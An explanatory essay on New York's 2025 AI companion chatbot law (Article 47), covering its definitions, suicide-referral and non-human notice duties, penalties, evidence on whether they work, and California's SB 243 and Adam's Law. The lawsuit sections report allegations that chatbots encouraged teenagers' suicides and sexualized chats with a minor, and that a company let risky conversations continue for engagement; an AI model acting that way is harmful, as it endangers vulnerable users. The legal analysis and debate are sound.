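# New York's 2025 law on AI companion chatbots

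## What the law requires and whom it covers

Companion chatbots are conversational programs that people use for company, some as friends or romantic partners and others as a substitute for a therapist. The law firm Carpenter Wellington, in *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards*, distinguishes them from chatbots that are "merely task-oriented". An exchange with a task assistant ends when the task is done, such as repairing a spreadsheet formula, whereas a companion chatbot stores what the user told it last week, adapts its personality to the user's taste and keeps the conversation going. In *State of the State*, her annual message to the legislature, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul (2025), called the market for these products largely unregulated. She warned that 24-hour emotional support could lead to unhealthy or harmful relationships, especially for young or vulnerable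 users.

Article 47 of New York's General Business Law, in force since 5 November 2025, requires companies that provide AI companion chatbots to watch for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, refer those users to crisis services, and remind every user that they are not talking to a human. Maine, Texas and Utah already had laws requiring some chatbots to disclose that they are not human, but according to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*, New York and California (with its SB 243) were the first states to set special requirements for chatbots that simulate human relationships.

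### From bill to budget

In her January message, Hochul promised legislation that would require safety features against self-harm and reminders that the user is dealing with a machine. The law came through a budget bill, S3008, which reached the Senate on 22 January 2025. On 13 March, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel introduced a separate bill, A6767, which would have created an Article 47 under the same title. Its text, in the New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2025), has an unfilled "Part __" in the heading, the form that budget bills use for their chapters, so its drafters probably had the budget in mind. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, also has a claim to credit for the law. In her press release, the New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez's Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26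 State Budget*, she credits provisions from two of her bills, S5668 and S934.

The legislature then reworked the governor's version. The New York State Senate's *Adopted Budget Report for SFY 2025-2026* (2025) says the changes modified the definition of "AI companion", clarified provisions and removed "prescriptive language". The result became Part U of S3008C, a bill with dozens of unrelated parts, including ones on a waste tire fee and the deer hunting program (New York State Assembly, *A03008 Summary*). Both houses passed the bill on 7 May, and Hochul signed it on 9 May as Chapter 58 of the year's laws, according to FastDemocracy's *Enacts into law major components of legislation* (2025). Companies had 180 days to prepare.

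A6767 was the more demanding text in nearly every respect:

| | A6767 (March 2025) | Article 47 as enacted (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis protocol | Suicidal ideation and self-harm, physical harm to others, financial harm to others | Suicidal ideation and self-harm only, but with an express duty to detect them |
| Non-human notice | A scripted statement, spoken or in bold capitals of at least 16-point type | Any clear and conspicuous wording, spoken or written |
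| Opening notice | At the start of every interaction | At the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day |
| Exemptions | One, for customer information systems | Three |
| Who may sue | People harmed as a result of a violation | The attorney general |
| Daily penalties | None | Up to $15,000 |

A6767 would have required operators to use a script saying that the AI companion was a computer program "unable to feel human emotion". No operator has to make that statement, but some compliance websites present it as binding. PlainStamp's *New York AI Companion Models*, last verified in May 2026 according to the page, lists the scripted sentence, the 16-point type and a protocol for threats of harm to others as current New York law. It also includes the $15,000 penalty, which A6767 never contained. Operators would come to little harm by meeting duties that do not exist, but users who relied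 on the page would expect protections that the legislature left out.

### What counts as an AI companion

The definition in section 1700 begins with purpose. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), an AI companion is a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user, and it must do so by three means:

1. retaining information on earlier sessions and on the user's preferences, to personalize the interaction and keep the user engaged;
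2. asking unprompted or unsolicited questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to what the user wrote;
3. sustaining an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The definition joins the three criteria with "and", so a system that lacks any one of them is not legally an AI companion, however intimate it feels to the user. The relationship can be romantic, platonic or one of companionship. The definition covers generative AI, other kinds of AI, and "emotional recognition algorithms", meaning software that detects feelings from text, voice, facial movement or the way a person walks.

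Of the three criteria, the unprompted question does the most to determine which products the law covers. Many chatbots now have memory, and people will discuss personal matters with almost any chatbot. Software that raises the user's feelings without being prompted is less common. The operator of a role-play app that remembers its users and flirts with them, but only ever responds to what they type, could therefore reasonably argue that Article 47 does not apply to it.

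The law exempts three kinds of systems. The first is a system that a business uses solely for customer service, or strictly to give users information about its own products, services and accounts. The second is any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements or for research or technical assistance. The third is a system that a business uses solely for internal purposes or employee productivity. Because the second exemption says "primarily" rather than "solely", a research tool can have secondary uses and remain exempt, but a customer service bot loses its exemption if the business also uses it for something else.

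An operator is any person or business that operates an AI companion for a user or provides one to a user. The term also covers members, affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners of such a business, so a parent company cannot assume that only the subsidiary named on the app has duties under the law. It is less clear whether the term covers a company that only supplies the underlying language model to an app maker, because section 1700 has no rule on whether supplying a component counts as "providing" the AI companion.

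A user is any natural person who uses an AI companion for personal use within the state, other than the operator and its agents and affiliates. The definition depends on where the use takes place, not where the person lives, so a tourist chatting in a Manhattan hotel is a user. Users can be any age, and Article 47 has no separate rules for minors. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* drafts a separate Article 48, which would ban companion features considered unsafe for minors.

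The law clearly covers a typical romantic companion app. Suppose the app remembers that its user quarrelled with a sister on Sunday, sends a message on Monday asking whether the user still feels hurt, and continues the subject through the week. It meets all three parts of the definition. Its maker sells it as a partner, which makes its purpose plain, and no exemption comes close to applying.

A shop's service bot that tracks parcels and handles returns falls outside the definition because it does not simulate a relationship, and the first exemption would protect it anyway. The law could apply if the shop gave the bot a persona that remembered customers and asked about their moods, because the shop would no longer be using it "solely" for customer service. PlainStamp's notes list standard customer support bots as "likely outside scope", but its automated lookup returns Article 47 as a mandatory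 rule for live chat customer support in New York.

The definition is hardest to apply to a general-purpose assistant with memory. A user might tell such an assistant about her divorce in the spring and ask it for a pasta recipe in the autumn. If it only supplies the recipe, it does not meet the second part of the definition. If it also asks how she has been coping since the divorce, it has used its memory and asked an unsolicited question about her emotions. If she answers and the conversation continues over the following weeks, it arguably meets the third part too.

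The remaining dispute is over the phrase "designed to simulate". The maker could argue that it designed the product to be useful and that its warmth is only politeness. The attorney general could answer that a friendly persona, long memory and personal check-ins are design choices that together simulate a relationship. Section 1700 does not specify whether "designed" refers to the maker's stated purpose or the system's actual behavior. It also does not specify whether the "system" is the whole assistant or can be a single companion persona within it.

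An assistant that a company sells for coding and research fits the second exemption well. It fits less well if the company also advertises it for advice on relationships and low moods, because the exemption depends on marketing as well as design. The exemption also sets no measure for "primarily", so the answer could differ depending on whether it is judged by share of use, advertising or features.

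Article 47 probably does not cover an assistant that only answers what people ask it, but the same assistant with regular, unprompted emotional check-ins is at real risk of being covered. Under the enacted text, conversation alone is never enough. Fenwick's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* describes the definition more broadly, as reaching models that simulate human conversation, relationships or emotional support, which would cover every assistant on the market. Vanel's bill, A6767, came closer to that description. It covered systems that "simulate social human interaction" by retaining information, asking questions, giving advice and talking about personal well-being, and most assistants with memory do all of that. The enacted definition is narrower, and the change looks deliberate.

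### The crisis protocol and the non-human notice

Section 1701, *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025), prohibits anyone from operating or providing an AI companion without a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address signs of suicidal ideation or self-harm in what a user tells it. An operator with no protocol therefore breaks the law even if no user is ever in danger. The article defines self-harm as intentional self-injury, with or without the intent to cause death, so the duty covers a user who writes about cutting without wanting to die. It does not define suicidal ideation, which ordinarily means thinking about, considering or planning suicide.

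The protocol must include at least two steps. The system must detect such expressions when a user makes them to the AI companion, and then show the user a notification with a referral to an appropriate crisis service, such as the 988 suicide prevention and behavioral health crisis hotline or a crisis text line. For example, if a user types that he has been counting his pills, the system must make a reasonable effort to recognize the remark as a possible sign of suicidal thoughts, even though it contains no word like "suicide", and then show him the notification.

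Beyond that, the duty is vague. The protocol must "address" the danger as well as detect it, and the list of steps "includes but is not limited to" detection and referral, so the drafters evidently thought more might be necessary, but they did not specify what. The section does not expressly require the operator to alert a human being, stop the conversation, or contact the police or the family. The phrase "reasonable efforts" favors the operator, because one missed message does not by itself prove a violation if the system for catching such messages was reasonable.

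Section 1702, reproduced in full in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), requires the operator to tell the user clearly and conspicuously, aloud or in writing, that the user is not communicating with a human. The operator must give this notice at the beginning of any interaction, though the opening notice "need not exceed once per day", and then at least every three hours while an interaction continues.

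If a user talks to an AI companion from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m., the operator must give a notice at 9, another by noon and a third by 3 p.m. If the user returns at 8 p.m., the operator does not have to give another opening notice, because it has already given one that day. The next notice is due at 11 p.m. if the session is still going. A6767 had no daily limit, so it would have required a notice at the start of the evening session too.

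That is the most natural way to count, but it rests on two assumptions that section 1702 does not confirm. The first is that the evening session is a new interaction. Many apps show the user one continuous thread, and if the evening session continues the morning's interaction, five hours have passed since the last notice and another is due as soon as the user returns. The second assumption concerns the word "day", which could mean a calendar day or a period of 24 hours. A user who starts again at 12:30 a.m. must get a new opening notice under the first meaning but not under the second.

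Short accounts of the rule also differ. Gonzalez's press release describes a notification at least once daily and for ongoing chats of more than three hours, which readers could mistake for one reminder per long chat. Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* puts the notification at the beginning of an interaction and every three hours after that, which is closer to the statute. A cautious operator can avoid the problem by showing the notice at the start of every session and restarting the three-hour clock each time.

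### Penalties, the fund and severability

Only the attorney general has express power to enforce these duties. Under section 1703 (New York State Senate, *Enforcement*, 2025), the attorney general may sue on evidence that an operator has broken the law or is about to. The attorney general may seek an injunction, civil penalties of up to $15,000 per day "for a violation" of section 1701 or 1702, and any other remedy the court considers appropriate. Article 47 does not include the private right of action in A6767, which would have let people sue if a violation caused them to be injured through self-harm or caused someone else to harm them physically or financially.

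If an operator runs an AI companion without a crisis protocol for 30 days, a court can impose a penalty of up to $450,000 for that single violation ($15,000 per day).

The maximum penalty is uncertain when many users are involved. Suppose an operator has 10,000 users in New York and gives none of them the non-human notice for those same 30 days. The maximum is still $450,000 if the missing notice is one violation, but $4.5 billion if the operator commits a separate violation against each user. The text supports both readings. Section 1702 creates a duty to notify "a user", which suggests counting each user separately. Section 1703 attaches the daily penalty to "a violation", and a single faulty design looks like one violation, however many people use the product. It is also uncertain whether the daily maximum is $15,000 or $30,000 for an operator that lacks both the protocol and the notice.

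Article 42 of the same General Business Law, on social media companies' terms of service, has a clearer penalty formula. It sets the penalty at up to $15,000 "per violation per day", according to the New York State Senate's *Violations and remedies*. This wording doesn't define a single violation, but it does establish that each violation counts separately. Article 42 is also more lenient than Article 47. It directs courts to consider a company's good-faith attempts to comply, and it allows 30 days to cure a violation before any penalty. An operator under Article 47 has no right to a cure period and can be liable from the first day.

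Penalties go into a suicide prevention fund, not to the users whom a violation has hurt. Part U created the fund in the state finance law, and the comptroller, the tax commissioner and the Office of Mental Health hold it jointly. It can also receive appropriations, grants, gifts and bequests. The New York State Senate's *Suicide prevention fund* (2025) limits its use to the Office of Mental Health's work on suicide prevention, education and awareness. Each year the office's commissioner must report how much the fund paid out, to whom, for what purpose and by what process.

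Section 1704, the last in the article, limits any court ruling against part of the article to the clause in dispute and states that the legislature would have passed the rest without that clause (AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*, 2025). For example, a successful challenge to the notice that the companion is not human would leave the crisis protocol in force.

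## The case for crisis referrals and reminders, and whether they work

Supporters of Article 47 want the crisis protocol because some people tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts they would tell nobody else, so a referral from the chatbot may be their only prompt to get help. They want regular reminders that the chatbot is not human because people grow attached to software that behaves like a person, and the interruptions might weaken that attachment. The argument for the crisis protocol has stronger evidence, although most of it concerns the size of the problem rather than whether referrals work.

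### Why supporters want the two duties

When Hochul proposed the duties in January 2025, she cited "a time of unprecedented loneliness". She repeated the phrase in November, in an open letter reminding AI companies that the law was now in force, and this time applied it to young people. WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025) quotes her warning that young people who turn to AI for friendship without adequate safety standards risk "poor social development and dire outcomes". The same letter described New York as "pioneering responsible AI", according to the Hudson Valley Post. Although Hochul emphasized young people, the statute gives teenagers and adults the same protection.

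Assemblymember Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat, made the fullest case for the duties in WSKG's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). He compared the crisis protocol to mandatory reporting, which requires some professionals to alert the authorities when they suspect that a person is in danger. The comparison slightly overstates the law, since an operator only has to refer the user to a hotline and need not report anything. But this difference also helps his case, because it shows how little the state is asking for. Bores was also careful about the benefit, saying that with referrals "maybe" people would get help in time.

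Bores said that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it and react to it as a human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process". Hochul's administration also described the reminders as a way to interrupt people who use a companion for long periods, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* (2025).

Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, backed the proposal on the day Hochul announced it. Its chief executive, James Steyer, called the self-harm safeguards "particularly vital" because young people often look to technology for mental health support. Unlike Bores, he defended the reminders as transparency and "a critical baseline consumer protection". Bores's argument fails if the notice does not weaken attachment, but if consumers have a right to be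 told what they are dealing with, the notice is justified whether or not it changes their behavior.

Some parents have asked Hochul for more than Article 47 contains. In December 2025 a group of New York parents, some of whom had lost children to the harms of chatbots and social media, urged her to sign the RAISE Act, a separate bill on the largest AI developers. In a letter published by Tech Oversight (2025), they wrote that a company whose model encourages self-harm in minors should have to delay its release until the problem is fixed. When Article 47 took effect, Attorney General Letitia James also spoke of people "encouraged by AI bots to hurt themselves". Yet Article 47 does not expressly prohibit such encouragement. Its protocol is triggered by what the user says, and the companion's own conduct is covered only by the vague duty to "address" the user's suicidal thoughts.

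The industry also starts from loneliness when it defends companions. WSKG quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, saying that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants something like 15. He gave no source for these figures. Article 47 does not stop companies from selling companionship to lonely people, which is much of the reason for calling it a minimum.

### The deaths of Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine

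Two deaths dominate the debate, but only one came early enough to have influenced the law. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024, according to the ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. His mother, Megan Garcia, who lives in Florida, sued that October. (A research article, *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, wrongly says he began talking to the chatbot in October 2024.) The death and the lawsuit both came before Hochul's proposal of January 2025, and Senator Gonzalez's press release on the budget, published by the New York State Senate, cites "recent news stories" about the consequences of companion chatbots.

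Garcia's suit concerned Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters. She alleged that a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character had sexualized conversations with her son and encouraged him to take his own life. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) lists her main legal theories as negligence, both in the product's design and in the company's dealings with minors, and strict liability. Under strict liability, a company can owe damages for a harmful product without proof that it was careless. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, has argued against strict liability for AI because it could discourage companies from deploying systems that do more good than harm.

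The courts will not resolve that disagreement in this case, and no jury has tested Garcia's allegations about what the chatbot did. In January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI's maker and Google, which had hired the start-up's founders. The federal court in Florida dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case. The companies also agreed to settle suits from families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings contained no admission of liability, and the companies did not disclose the terms. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that Character.AI declined to comment. By the time of the settlement agreement, Character.AI had added parental controls and barred users under 18 from open-ended chat.

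Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, a few weeks before Hochul signed the budget (*Raine v. OpenAI* on Kris Yotam's wiki). His parents sued on 26 August, after the law was enacted but before it took effect, so the legislature could not have been responding to their case. He had been using ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose assistant. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), the family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (Raine and Raine, 2025) makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, and names both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants.

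OpenAI first expressed sympathy for the family and said it was reviewing the filing. On the day of the suit, it published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. OpenAI wrote that its "top priority" was to keep ChatGPT from making a difficult time worse, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

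The Raine case is still part of a growing group of suits against OpenAI. An order of the Superior Court of California (2026) lists it among the ChatGPT cases that a judge considered together in January 2026. The judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reported that lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco in October and expected them to join the group. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 suits by 1 December. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) treats OpenAI's liability as an open question.

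Article 47 was not in force when either death happened, so neither can show whether it works. Character.AI's personas fit the law's definition of an AI companion much better than ChatGPT does, and a general-purpose assistant might not be covered at all. According to the complaint in the Raine case, as summarized by Fortune (2025), OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were, but the company let them continue because it put engagement ahead of safety. If that is right, the problem was not a failure to detect the risk. Article 47 would have added a duty to show a referral, but it does not expressly require an operator to end a conversation, which the family says OpenAI should have done.

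### How many people confide in chatbots

Lawsuits about individual tragedies cannot show how common such conversations are, but surveys offer some evidence. One study cited in BMJ Group's *Experts warn of a generation learning to form emotional bonds* found that a third of teenagers use AI companions for social interaction. One in ten said AI conversations satisfied them more than human ones, and one in three said they would choose an AI companion over a person for a serious conversation.

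The last of these figures is the most useful to supporters, because it bears directly on whether people confide in chatbots. But it measures a preference about serious conversations in general, most of which have nothing to do with suicide. Teenagers answering a survey also do not apply the three criteria in section 1700, so the figures do not show what share of teenagers Article 47 protects.

OpenAI published a more direct figure in October 2025, when it disclosed that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or 0.15 percent, discuss suicide on the platform in a given week, according to JURIST. This supports the claim that people raise the subject with chatbots. It does not show how many of them were in danger, since people also discuss suicide when they are grieving or worried about a friend.

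A referral is also easier to defend than a more drastic response because a detector can wrongly flag many people. A hypothetical detector that caught 95 percent of those 1.2 million people and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else would show a referral each week to 1.14 million people who had discussed suicide and about 8 million who had not. Seven of every eight notifications would be unnecessary, and the detector would still miss 60,000 people. An unneeded hotline number would irritate a user briefly, but sending the police to 8 million people would be intolerable. Because Article 47 requires such a mild response, an operator can set its detector to flag doubtful cases, though users who see the notification too often may learn to ignore it.

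### Does detection and referral work?

The crisis protocol can help someone only if the system recognizes the danger and shows a referral, and the user then acts on it. The law governs the first two steps. Research on those steps gives good reason to doubt that companion chatbots handle crises well without a requirement to do so.

*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of the research, describes the largest test. Experimenters sent more than 1,000 crisis messages, some more explicit than others, to five companion apps and classed more than half of the replies as unhelpful or risky. The review also describes an analysis of 3,200 real conversations about mental health with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Of these, 37 percent contained crisis messages, which included both suicidal and homicidal topics. That percentage covers only conversations that were already about mental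 health, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's 0.15 percent.

The experiment supports some kind of rule, but it doesn't fully match what Article 47 requires. The experimenters judged the chatbot's whole reply, while the statute lists only two steps, detection and a notification with a referral. An app could display the 988 number beneath a cold or harmful answer and still have taken both steps. A court would have to decide whether the app had also made reasonable efforts to "address" the danger.

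*Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found weaknesses in how chatbots detect a crisis. Experts examined Wysa, a mental health chatbot, and Replika, a companion app. Both eventually recognized a crisis, but the experts thought they took too long and needed the user to state a significant risk directly. Some responses seemed likely to cause further harm. These are expert judgments of two products, not a measured failure rate, but they show that the hard case for the law is a user who only hints at the risk. If a court judged "reasonable efforts" by what comparable apps could manage, a detector that caught only plain statements might pass.

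These results are weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 would perform. Those models are far more capable, and their stronger grasp of language should help them notice hints. They may still respond badly to what they notice, since the Raine complaint alleges that the chatbot detected the danger and did so. Prepared test messages also poorly represent a long relationship. The Raines' lawyers describe conversations that began with homework help, and a chatbot that handles a sudden crisis message well could still respond badly over weeks of conversation with the same person.

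The supporters' case is weakest on whether referrals lead people to get help. Neither study could have measured this. In one, experimenters wrote the messages, so there was no person in distress to follow up, and in the other, experts assessed the chatbots. Bores's "maybe" is a fair summary of this evidence.

Some users may also resist a referral. Users often open up to a chatbot "precisely because they know it isn't human", according to Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media and technology researcher at Michigan State University. They believe it will not judge them, tease them or turn a whole school against them. A hotline referral directs them to talk to another person, which is what they were avoiding. A crisis text line, one of the services Article 47 names, may be easier than a phone call, and the person who answers is at least a stranger.

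Referrals take little effort to provide, so they could still be worth requiring even if only a small fraction of users followed them. But New York cannot easily tell whether they are, because Article 47 does not require operators to publish how many referrals they make. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, raised the problem of measurement when it asked for a veto of the bill that became Article 48, New York's later law on chatbot features for minors. It objected that the state was adding a second layer of regulation before anyone could measure the effect of the first. It urged New York to refine "proven models" instead, but if Article 47's effect cannot yet be measured, that law is not yet a proven model either.

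### Do reminders weaken attachment?

The strongest criticism of the non-human notice comes from two researchers who favor regulating chatbots. In an opinion paper published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* on 18 February 2026, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Campos-Castillo argue that mandatory reminders may do nothing for many users and may harm some. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains their reasoning.

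Laestadius and Campos-Castillo first note that multiple studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know the chatbot is not human and become strongly attached anyway. They had seen this in their own research on Replika, which its maker openly advertises as an AI. Laestadius told Kokal (2026), in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, that users still formed long-term friendships and romances with it, and that a person can know that something is not human and still feel that it is "a bit sentient". A notice that the user is not communicating with a human corrects a mistake that most users are not making and does not change that feeling.

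This is strong evidence against the idea that people become attached because they have forgotten they are talking to an AI. It is weaker evidence against Bores, who conceded that users know this and argued that reminders work by interrupting the conversation. Studies of what users know cannot show how an interruption affects them.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that reminders could backfire. If people confide in chatbots because chatbots are not human, a reminder might encourage them to confide more, which tends to deepen attachment. It could also sadden people who depend on the chatbot for support. The researchers cite work on a "bittersweet paradox", in which people take comfort from a chatbot but are hurt by knowing it is not a person. Laestadius said a reminder may make someone who is already isolated "feel even more alone". The researchers worry most that a vulnerable user,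 told that the companion does not exist in this reality, might want to leave this reality to join it. Campos-Castillo pointed out that a young person who died by suicide had expressed that wish in a final message.

The sadness and the attachment come from research on users, but it is an inference that a scheduled notice would make either one worse. The final message shows that such a wish can exist, but not that a reminder produced it. The closest evidence is again from Replika, where some users described feeling suicidal after their chatbot behaved erratically and broke the illusion of a stable partner. That finding is serious, but a companion whose personality suddenly changes is a much greater shock than a scheduled line of text. An expert panel of the American Psychological Association took the opposite view and encouraged developers to include such notifications, a point Kokal raised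 with Laestadius in the interview.

New York's rule reduces the risk in one respect. Critics of reminders are concerned about messages saying that the chatbot cannot feel human emotion, but New York does not require that statement, so operators can choose gentler words. They have much less freedom over timing. Laestadius wants researchers to work out when reminders should be sent and "when they should be paused", but section 1702 has no exception for a user in distress. A notice due at the three-hour mark must be sent even if the user has just begun to talk about suicide. Someone who chats for 20 minutes a day sees one notice at most, while people who talk for hours at a stretch see several. These heavy users are the ones Hochul most wanted to interrupt, and they probably include many of those Laestadius most fears upsetting.

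An experiment could answer much of this. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them. Laestadius told Kokal that real-world data would have to come from people in emotional crisis, who are hard to study in a laboratory and on whom an ethics board would hesitate to allow experiments. This makes it difficult to study the most vulnerable users, but less difficult to study everyone else. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 183 people to examine the effects of companion chatbots themselves. A similar trial could give reminders to half its participants and compare how attached each group became.

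The companies hold the data on users in crisis. Laestadius would like them to open their records to outside researchers and commit in advance to publishing the results, whatever they are. Meanwhile, she supports a narrower rule that doesn't require this data: a chatbot should never lie to users about what it is, and no company should be ambiguous about it in its marketing.

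## The case for stronger duties: California's SB 243 and the laws of 2026

Article 47 lets an operator design a companion however it likes, as long as the operator refers users in danger to a crisis service and reminds all users that the companion is not human. Attorney General Letitia James, Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Common Sense Media want New York to regulate the design itself, at least for minors. In January 2026, less than three months after the law took effect, Gonzalez introduced S9051, a bill she had developed with the other two. None of the three criticized Article 47 in the New York State Senate press release *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, but Gonzalez warned that "the longer we wait to regulate these applications", the more children would be vulnerable. New York had just regulated them, so she evidently thought the existing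 rules were not enough.

Common Sense Media's fact sheet for legislators, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), makes the case for stronger duties. Chatbots simulate intimacy by mirroring the user's emotions, offering constant validation and being available at any hour. Young people become attached unusually fast, and the attachment can displace real relationships. General-purpose assistants can cause the same harm, because a teenager who starts with homework and moves on to personal matters tends to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend. A notice every three hours doesn't change any of these features, and a referral appears only after the user mentions suicide or self-harm.

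The fact sheet has better evidence of use than of harm. Nearly three-quarters of teenagers said in 2025 that they had used AI companions, more than half used them regularly, and a third had felt uncomfortable with a chatbot's behavior. The organization also cites lawsuits and its own tests, in which chatbots easily produced sexual content and dangerous advice. None of this evidence isolates the effect of a single feature, such as memory or flattery, so lawmakers who ban particular features are relying on a plausible account of how attachment forms.

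### How SB 243 differs from Article 47

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 on 13 October 2025, five months after Hochul signed Article 47. The table compares the two laws, using the text in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) and California's 2026 changes.

| | Article 47 (New York) | SB 243 (California) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those designed to simulate a sustained relationship by three listed means | Those capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship |
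| Exemptions | Customer service; tools "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help; internal business use | Bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical help; limited video game bots; simple voice assistants |
| Non-human notice | Every user, at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and every three hours | Only where a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human |
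| Suicide and self-harm | Detect what users express and refer them to a crisis service | Prevent the chatbot from producing such content, and refer users who express it |
| Users known to be minors | No separate duties | Until the end of 2026: AI disclosure, break reminders every three hours, limits on sexual content |
| Publication | None | Protocol on the operator's website; annual reports from 1 July 2027 |
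| Who may sue | The attorney general | Anyone who suffers an injury because of a violation |
| Payment | Penalties of up to $15,000 per day, to a suicide prevention fund | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, to the injured person, plus legal fees |

California's definition covers more products than New York's. Andrew Eichen and Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen note that it depends on what a system can do, so it can cover a chatbot that wasn't designed for companionship. In *Adam's Law* (2026), they conclude that it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. A role-play app that never asks an unprompted question may fall outside Article 47, but SB 243 would very likely cover it. California's exemptions are also narrower. A coding assistant that people also confide in could be exempt in New York because of how its maker designed and marketed it, but California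 exempts only bots used solely for an exempt purpose.

New York is stricter than California about telling users that a chatbot is not human. In California, an app openly sold as an AI, like Replika, may not have to notify adult users at all. California's looser rule is a weakness if consumers have a right to regular disclosure, but an advantage if reminders hurt isolated users.

The most important difference is that California's protocol must also prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, while New York's is triggered by what the user says. An operator whose app shows a hotline number beneath a harmful reply may satisfy Article 47, but in California it would also have to show that it had a protocol for preventing such replies. SB 243 sets no standard for how well the protocol must work, however, so an operator could argue that one harmful reply does not prove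 a violation.

SB 243's extra duties toward minors have two large gaps. They apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, and the law does not require operators to find out. The sexual-content rule covers only images and direct statements that the minor should engage in sexual conduct, so it leaves out much written role-play, the kind of conversation Megan Garcia alleged in her lawsuit. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, tried to close the second gap with another bill, SB 300. According to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026), the bill would have extended the rule from images to any sexually explicit material and replaced "reasonable measures" with a flat duty to prevent it. The Senate passed SB 300, but on 30 August 2026 the Assembly moved it to the inactive file at a member's request, and it was still there on 1 September.

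California will also collect data that New York does not. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, and the office must post the data online. Many of the same companies operate in both states, so these figures may become the best available evidence about New York's referrals too. They will not show how many users contacted a crisis service, and a high count could mean either that many users were in danger or that the detector was oversensitive.

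Unlike New York, California leaves enforcement of SB 243 to injured people rather than the attorney general, although the law's duties add to those under other laws. A plaintiff must show "injury in fact", meaning a real harm and not just a broken rule. The minimum of $1,000 per violation makes small cases worth bringing, because someone who lost $50 through ten violations could recover $10,000. Businesses dislike this kind of provision. When an early version of S9051 included a private right of action, The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* predicted that this right would attract lawyers looking for settlements. The council, which represents New York employers, preferred enforcement by the attorney general alone.

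### Adam's Law

California's legislature had already tried to regulate design in 2025. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts or violence, or of sexually explicit interactions, according to California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025). Newsom vetoed it. In 2026 Bauer-Kahan, Padilla and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. Its list of harmful outputs builds on AB 1064, according to California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, but its test is easier for companies to meet, because they can still offer children a chatbot capable of producing those outputs as long as they take reasonable measures to prevent them. The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on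 10 September.

An operator must either determine every user's age or give all users the protections meant for children. For apps, it will mostly rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system, which asks for the user's age when someone sets up an account and tells the app whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult. Chatbots on the web need another method, and Eichen and Leong report that California's draft regulations do not accept a user's own statement of age. Most of the law does not apply to companies that exclude minors. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reported that Anthropic had negotiated its way out of the bill because it does not allow users under 18. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), still requires such companies to check ages and publish how they do it.

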